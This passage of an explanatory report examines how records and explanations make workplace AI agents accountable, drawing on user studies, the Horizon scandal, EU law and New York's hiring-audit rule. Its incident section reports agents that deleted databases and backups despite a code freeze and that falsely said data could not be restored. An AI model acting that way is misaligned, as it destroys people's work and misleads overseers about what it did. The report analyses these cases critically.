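Because a person had to accept each change, the team always had someone to ask about it. But the person who accepted a change was often not the one who had requested it, so each could have assumed the other had checked it. The study did not test for missed errors, so it does not show whether this happened. It also used GPT-4o mini, which is much weaker than current models, and little was at stake.

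### Working on the same canvas

In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) let people and agents make changes at the same time. They ran two studies with professional designers, each of whom worked alone with an agent in Figma, a design program. The agent built web pages one step at a time, and a small character on the canvas showed where it was working.

All ten designers in the first study said they could anticipate the agent's next steps. Some noticed before it finished that it had misunderstood the task or that their own instructions had been unclear. Others prepared material for the next part of the page while it worked. One preferred watching the agent to reading its account of its plans: "I just see it creating a button, and I know what's happening."

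Even when designers knew when to step in, doing so could make things worse. The agent looked at how the whole canvas had changed without separating its own changes from the designer's, and it sometimes misread or reversed the designer's edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked and saved their ideas for the interview afterwards.

For the second study, the researchers built Cleo, an agent that recorded the two sets of changes separately and revised its plan when a designer's edit conflicted with the plan or pointed in a new direction. Twelve designers gave Cleo 255 requests. They worked alongside it during about a third of these, for example by correcting one element to show what they wanted or finishing a job it had not reached yet. They did not watch it at all during about 30% of the requests.

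The two studies involved different designers and tasks, so they do not show how much the separate records helped. Son and colleagues also did not measure whether the finished designs were better. But the first study gives a practical reason for attribution, apart from auditing. An agent that cannot tell who made a change may undo a person's correction. If the finance manager restored the supplier's old account number, such an agent might see that it didn't match the invoice and put the fraudster's number back.

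### Showing work too early

One of the Google employees had left an unfinished poster in the team's shared folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the employee said it was looking good. Team Agent then posted a link to the poster for everyone to see.

The agent had permission to open the folder, but the employee had relied on colleagues not to look in it, or to be tactful enough not to share what they found. Teams could stop the agent from reading a message or document by tagging it #NoAgent, but someone had to think of doing so beforehand.

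Similar worries arose when one Team Agent served several chats and remembered what it learned in each. A participant feared that information from a 20-person chat could turn up in a 1,500-person chat. The developers had already prevented the agent from using private conversations in group chats. That protected people who confided in it, but some participants found that it made the agent less useful. They compared it unfavourably with a good program manager, who can act on what people say privately without repeating it. Another participant pointed out that even engineers could not always tell what they should share widely.

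### When colleagues are on display too

Several participants felt that Team Agent was watching them. One said, "it feels like big brother." Its developers had given it a coaching function to encourage healthy communication, and the agent sometimes sent people private messages about their tone. In one case, it had taken a sarcastic joke seriously. Another participant felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid its complaints.

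One participant said they had responded by moving sensitive conversations about hiring to a chat without the agent. Another wanted a private space simply to feel more independent. A third suspected that their team was using its chat less, though the researchers did not measure this.

Qadri and colleagues say that Team Agent gathered and stored data in functionally the same way as the company's email and chat systems. They think people became more aware of surveillance because the agent took part in conversations and presented itself as a colleague. An agent that did its tasks and left people's manners alone might therefore cause less unease. Team Agent could start a private conversation only with people on a list of those who had consented, but one participant did not remember anyone on the team doing so.

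Even a quieter agent would leave a record human colleagues could read. Song, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, studied this kind of exposure among people in South Korea who shared accounts for ChatGPT and similar services. These were mostly chatbots, not team agents, but everyone sharing an account could usually see its history. The researchers surveyed 245 people, 23% of whom shared an account with co-workers, and interviewed 36. Privacy was the rule people mentioned most often, but 30 of the 36 interviewees admitted looking at other people's conversations.

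When people knew others could see their conversations, they wrote more politely, left out sensitive details, deleted conversations or opened separate accounts. One interviewee, who led a team at work, deleted everything. She worried that colleagues who saw her questions might think "she doesn't even know this".

Self-censorship can also make the record less useful, as Nguyen's argument about transparency would suggest. A finance employee who is unsure whether a change of bank details requires a phone call may be too embarrassed to ask the agent in the channel, and so ask it privately or not at all. The channel would then contain a confident-sounding request to pay but no sign of the employee's doubt, which is what an auditor would most want to know about.

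People may object to exposing conversations to any audience. *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (2026) asked knowledge workers what they would be unwilling to share with either a person or an AI system. Conversations were the most common answer in both groups, although fewer than one in five people named them. One participant called conversations "more unpredictable and less controlled" than finished work. Others worried about revealing private feedback on employees or having remarks taken out of context.

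### The case for open channels

Shared histories also helped people learn. One of Song and colleagues' interviewees used to tell the chatbot to "shorten" a text, but started asking for cuts of 30% or 50% after seeing that someone else always gave it a target length. At Google, an engineer had posted a design document in a chat, where it went unnoticed for a month. When a senior colleague asked Team Agent for a good design document, the agent found this one, and the colleague approved it.

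Shopify, which makes software for online shops, requires its coding agent, River, to work in public. River works in the company's Slack, where it declines direct messages and suggests a public channel instead. Tobias Lütke, who founded the company, writes on Shopify's website that more than 100 people follow the channel where he works with River, and that they add context and sometimes take over a task. Willison (2026), in *Learning on the Shop floor*, quotes Lütke as saying that they also learn from watching. Willison compares River to Midjourney, an image generator that people at first used mainly in public chat channels, where they could copy each other's successful prompts.

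According to Shopify's *Under the River*, when an engineer working with a private agent finds a clever way to investigate a fault, nobody else learns the method, and it is lost when the session ends. A finance team could lose knowledge in the same way. If an employee instead asks a shared agent how to confirm a new bank account, colleagues who read the answer may realise that they have been skipping a step.

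Shopify's figures suggest that River has become popular and more useful. According to ZenML's *Building a Public AI Agent Workspace for Organizational Learning*, which summarises Lütke's account, 5,938 employees used River in 4,450 channels over 30 days. In two months, the share of River's proposed code changes that ended up in the company's software rose from 36% to 77%. ZenML attributes the rise to collective learning and teams' improvements to River's instructions.

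Openness may well have contributed, but no one compared River with a similar agent that worked in private. A better underlying model or a different mix of tasks could also have raised the figure. There were about three channels for every four users, so many conversations may have had few readers besides the person who started them. Lütke's audience of 100 is unlikely to be typical, since employees have good reasons to follow the head of their company. He also risks less than a new employee would by looking "rusty", as he puts it, in public. The figures only count people who used River, so they don't show how many questions people decided against asking.

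### A curtain around the team

A factory experiment offers a way to keep some of the benefits of openness while reducing the pressure of being watched. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a mobile phone plant in southern China, where managers could see clearly across the production floor. Three undergraduates who had grown up in China worked on the production lines for a month, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

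Workers taught the students faster ways of doing the job, then warned them not to use these methods when a manager was near. One student estimated that workers could attach bar-code labels at least four times as fast as the official procedure allowed. Workers hid these methods because explaining them to managers took effort and might get the workers into trouble. As a result, lines produced less when managers were watching.

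Bernstein then returned to run an experiment. He had planned to make the work more visible, but changed his mind after a worker remarked that the workers would be more productive behind curtains. He put curtains around two randomly chosen lines out of about 16 for five months. Average output on those lines rose from 216 working devices an hour to 240, while output on the other lines stayed at about 218. Using statistical models, he estimated that the curtains added between 15 and 25 devices an hour, or roughly 7% to 12% of the earlier output.

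Two lines are a small sample, even with a day and a night shift on each. Output also rose on the night shift, where workers thought the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing. That doesn't fit the common objection that people work harder because they know researchers are studying them.

Workers behind the curtains became more open with each other. They helped at neighbouring stations, learned each other's jobs and tried out new ideas together. They also showed the line's true output on screens that everyone inside could see.

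Managers could still walk in whenever they liked and see output and quality in the reports from the factory's computers. But workers also kept a whiteboard outside the curtain, where they adjusted the hourly figures to match the target. The whiteboard resembled an agent's self-report, and the computer's count resembled an action log. Anyone who relied on the whiteboard would have thought output was steadier than it was.

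The experiment supports Erickson and Kellogg's argument that a group may work better when not everyone can see it. A finance team's equivalent of the curtain would be a channel that only the team can read, while auditors and managers outside the team could still see every change to bank details.

But a finance team should not hide as much as the factory workers did. The factory checked its devices for defects, so a shortcut that damaged them would probably have shown up in the figures. Calling a supplier to confirm a new account number may feel as pointless as the official way of attaching labels, because nearly every new number is genuine. A team that quietly stopped calling would pay its invoices faster, and its results could look just as good until a fraudster sent a false number. Someone outside the team therefore needs to be able to see whether each call took place.

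## What records and explanations achieved in incidents, courts and regulation

When an agent does serious damage, the people affected want it explained and put right, and sometimes want compensation. Published cases give some idea of how far the available records help them. In one of the best documented cases, from July 2025, an agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses.

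### A database deleted during a code freeze

Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from instructions in ordinary language. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his public posts. On 18 July he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with invented data and false reports. He then found that it had deleted his database despite a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. By his count, he had given that instruction eleven times in capital letters. His company's account, SaaStr's *Replit’s new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding*, puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

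Lemkin could see mostly what the agent told him in conversation. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent said it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told him, falsely, that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, had worked.

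The evidence differs for each part of this story. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion. The successful rollback disproved the claim about recovery. Lemkin could have found the right answer in Replit's quick-start guide, which explains that a rollback also reverses changes to the database, in a passage quoted by The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database*. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it may have been guessing. The only evidence that the agent "panicked" is its own later statement. Such self-reports are often wrong even about actions, and nobody seems to have published a log that would support this one.

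Lemkin told Nolan that if he had known more about AI, the same things would have happened, but he would have challenged the agent's account and found it was wrong.

The underlying fault was that Replit used one database for both testing and the live app, which SaaStr says it had never imagined. Because this fault lay outside the conversation, a perfect trace of the agent's steps might not have warned Lemkin about it, and he needed someone to tell him before he started.

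Masad responded by calling the deletion unacceptable and announcing separate databases for development and live use, better rollback and a mode in which the agent could only plan. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit also promised compensation. The app was only a demo, but Lemkin had lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's current documentation, *Development and production*, confirms that published apps now get their own live database. Replit creates it automatically on its current system, but users with an older type of development database must turn the option on when they publish. The planning mode may not solve the original problem either, because SaaStr doubts that it can enforce a code freeze. On 20 July, the agent broke another freeze seconds after Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce one.

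### Nine seconds in April 2026

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and the backups stored with it at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave a first-hand account on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

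When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it wrote what he calls a confession, listing the safety rules it had violated. Live Science quotes it in the headline *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Such a list can help a reader check which rules the agent had received, but it is much weaker evidence of why the agent broke them, because the model wrote it afterwards, in reply to a question that assumed it was at fault.

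Crane saw the deletion as a symptom of "systemic failures" at two vendors. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes how the cloud provider let the same request wipe the backups. That matters more for preventing a repeat than the confession does, because the agent would have caused a much smaller problem if it could have deleted the database but not the backups.

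The outage lasted 30 hours. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive joined the online discussion and helped restore data within an hour, though full reconstruction would take weeks. Crane's post was already spreading by then and eventually reached 4.5 million views.

In both cases, the person harmed complained in public, which made the company answer. The people who read the complaints acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, but complaining in public works best for people with an audience. An accountant who posts that her company's agent changed the wrong supplier's record can't expect a chief executive to reply.

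### The incidents nobody hears about

When an agent deletes work, a backup is sometimes more useful than any explanation. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes how William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, gave Claude a routine job and lost a year of lecture notes. The agent apologised for its "carelessness", and Baude recovered the files from copies in Dropbox.

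Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an agent with server access had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish television production, and because a backup failed, the producers had to edit it again from raw footage. The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. Both accounts could be true, since a person must have given the agent its access. But "the human factor" could mean whoever gave it access, whoever ran the backups or whoever typed the last instruction. Elish's work gives a reason to ask which, because the person who typed the last instruction may have had the least control.

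These cases are a selected sample. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells data security and can only collect disclosed cases. Many more may stay private. In a survey reported by Cawley (2026) in *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue*, more than half of UK firms said that an agent had gone rogue and affected their business or customers, though "gone rogue" could cover anything from a deleted database to an email sent too early.

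Published incidents cannot show how often a visible mistake leads to a repair, because they over-represent sudden, dramatic losses and victims who know how to attract attention. A wrong account number would never appear among them if someone quietly corrected it or if nobody noticed it.

### When one side controls the records

Lemkin could disprove the agent's claim by trying the rollback. Subpostmasters, who ran local post offices in the UK, had no such test when an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing from their branches. Horizon did not involve AI. Fujitsu supplied and ran it for the Post Office from 1999, and the Post Office generally made subpostmasters pay for shortfalls themselves. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of offences such as theft and false accounting in cases that used Horizon's figures.

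A subpostmaster could print reports for her own branch, but Fujitsu held the detailed audit data and its engineers' notes on known faults. Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts remotely, which the Post Office denied for years. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, so a subpostmaster who disagreed had to argue with a helpline. Post Office staff told many callers that nobody else had the problem. If her case reached court, judges presumed that the computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the best evidence.

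Subpostmasters got that evidence only after 555 of them sued as a group. Their experts examined Fujitsu's fault records, and a former Fujitsu engineer testified about remote access. In December 2019, the High Court rejected the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable, which the judge compared to "maintaining that the earth is flat", and found that bugs in the system had caused false shortfalls.

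The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, criticising the Post Office for failing to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon. Parliament quashed hundreds more through an Act in May 2024. Access to the records had led to an explanation and some redress, but for many people this came more than a decade after they had lost their savings, reputation or freedom. The Post Office settled the group lawsuit for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs took most of it.

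Horizon's accounts were closer to an action log than to a self-report, but they could still be wrong. An agent's log has the same weakness if the company that relies on it can also edit it, delete it or refuse to show it. In the invented payment example, the supplier's best protection would be records the finance team does not control, such as the supplier's own copy of the genuine invoice and the bank's record of the transfer.

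The comparison is limited because the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, and few companies have that sort of power over the people they deal with. But a worker who disputes an agent's record of her performance may also find that her employer holds all the evidence.

### What EU law requires, and from when

Several EU rules give people outside the IT department a right to information about automated systems. As of early December 2026, some of these rules apply and others do not yet. Most cover only particular uses.

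| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Workplace agents it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 26: logs, oversight and notice to workers | Start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the right-hand column | Agents for hiring, for managing or evaluating workers, or for other listed uses such as deciding on public benefits |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation of individual decisions | Start date passed on 2 August 2026, but probably little effect before December 2027 | Mostly the same agents, when a decision seriously affects someone |
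| AI Act, Article 50: telling people they are dealing with AI | Applies | Agents that communicate directly with people |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 15: explanation of automated decisions | Applies | Agents that make significant decisions about individuals without real human involvement |
| Platform Work Directive | Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026 | Systems that manage people who find work through a platform, such as couriers |

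The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. An annex lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, including filtering job applications, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring people's performance. The list does not include paying suppliers, but it would cover a caseworker's agent if the agent assessed whether someone qualified for essential public benefits.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace problems and monitor how the system works. It doesn't require a display that a non-developer can read. It lists minimum log contents, including who checked the results, only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. A hiring agent's log could comply with this article without naming the recruiter who accepted the agent's ranking.

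Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It does not entitle workers to read those logs. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. They must also tell individuals, such as job applicants, when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

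When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets the person affected ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation has to provide the explanation, so an employer cannot simply send a rejected applicant to the software company.

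Articles 12 and 26 were due to apply to these uses from 2 August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review confirms that the new date, 2 December 2027, covers AI used in employment. The Act will apply to systems already on the market or in use by then only once their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

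A hiring agent that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside these duties for some time. Agents change often, so the exemption may not last. But companies and regulators could well disagree about whether replacing the underlying model is a significant change in design.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention. Article 113 sets 2 August 2026 as the Act's general start date. But the right depends on the high-risk category, and the article that defines that category does not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers the whole Act, not just the postponed parts. On the most natural reading, an applicant rejected by an agent today cannot yet use the right, even though it is in the Act, but a court might disagree.

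The duties that already apply to ordinary team agents are lighter. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*, the requirement to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot kept its August 2026 date. If the finance agent emailed the supplier, the supplier should be able to tell that it was dealing with AI, but the Act would not entitle the supplier to a log of the payment. Employers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, though since the July amendment they no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

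Under the amended Act, the EU's AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and order it to keep documents. The Office supervises agents whose maker also developed the underlying model, which seems to describe Claude Tag. It can fine companies that break the rules, but until December 2027 it has few rules about workplace agents' records to enforce.

### A right to an explanation people can follow

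Data protection law already goes further in some cases. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She asked how the agency had reached this result. An Austrian court found that the agency had not told her enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the decision declined to act, so she still had no explanation. Another court then asked the EU's Court of Justice what she was entitled to know.

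In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court ruled that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency could tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

By this standard, an employer could not satisfy a rejected job applicant by handing over an agent's full trace. It might do better to tell her that she would have reached the interview stage with two more years of experience. To know that, someone would have to rerun the agent several times with the extra years added. Asking the agent for its reasons would be much easier, but its answer might not reflect how it made the decision, and the Court required an account of what the company actually did.

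The Court also ruled that a company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. Subpostmasters would have benefited from an independent body with that power, although someone still has to bring the case.

This right covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Companies cannot always avoid it by having someone else make the final decision. In 2023, the Court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The same may be true of an agent's rankings if a manager accepts every one.

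Data protection law might also help the supplier in the invented example, if the supplier is a self-employed person rather than a company. Her bank details would then be personal data, and she could ask the finance team what data it holds about her and where it got them. The answer should show that the new account number came from an emailed invoice. But the team normally has a month to reply, and the money would be gone by then.

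### Rights for people who work through platforms

The Platform Work Directive comes closest to giving workers all of Bovens's stages of accountability. It covers platforms, such as food delivery apps, that organise people's paid work through automated systems. Platforms must tell workers which systems monitor or make decisions about them, and which factors matter most in those decisions. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

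If a system makes or supports a decision about a courier's work, she can ask for an explanation in plain language and discuss the decision with a contact person who has the authority to do so. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending her account or refusing to pay her, the platform must give her written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. She can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if it no longer can, compensate her.

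The directive does not cover an accountant whose employer adds an agent to the finance channel, because she does not work through a platform. Couriers may have to wait for its protections, because a directive takes effect mainly through national laws. If a government is late in passing them, a worker generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The deadline was 2 December 2026, so it is too early to know whether platforms will give useful explanations or standard letters.

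### What happened when New York required disclosure

New York City has enforced a disclosure rule for automated hiring tools since 5 July 2023, long enough for people to study the results. Local Law 144 requires a bias audit within the year before an employer uses such a tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees.

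The central figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects or rejects people, it is

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the group selected most often

If a tool puts forward 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish that result and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. The ratio also describes groups, so a woman the tool rejects would not learn from it why she was rejected.

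For *Null Compliance* (2024), student investigators looked for these disclosures from 391 employers and found published audits for 18 and notices for 13. The study could not conclude from this that noncompliance was widespread, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell whether an employer with nothing on its website has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't cover it, or is breaking the law. Employers with poor audit results have the most reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

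Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded that New York City's AI hiring law was falling short of its goals. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a later audit by the New York State Comptroller, in December 2025, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*.

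The city had received only two complaints in two years. People are unlikely to complain about a tool they haven't been told exists, so the low number may not mean that few applicants had grounds to complain. A system that depends on complaints therefore works worst against employers who disclose nothing. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, also describes inconsistent handling of complaints and limited checks on the city's own initiative. The department agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

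The comptroller examined enforcement, and the students counted disclosures. They found that the responsible authority missed problems which other officials could find, and that most employers in one sample published nothing. Neither measured whether hiring became fairer, so the evidence does not show that publishing audits is useless. A law with a clearer scope and regular inspections might do better. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will be broader in scope than New York's, but they will also need authorities that look beyond what companies choose to report.

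New York has the same difficulty with its own software. A state audit in September 2026 criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report had documented a record number of tools. The higher count is some progress, but a list compiled from the agencies' own reports cannot show how many tools they left out.
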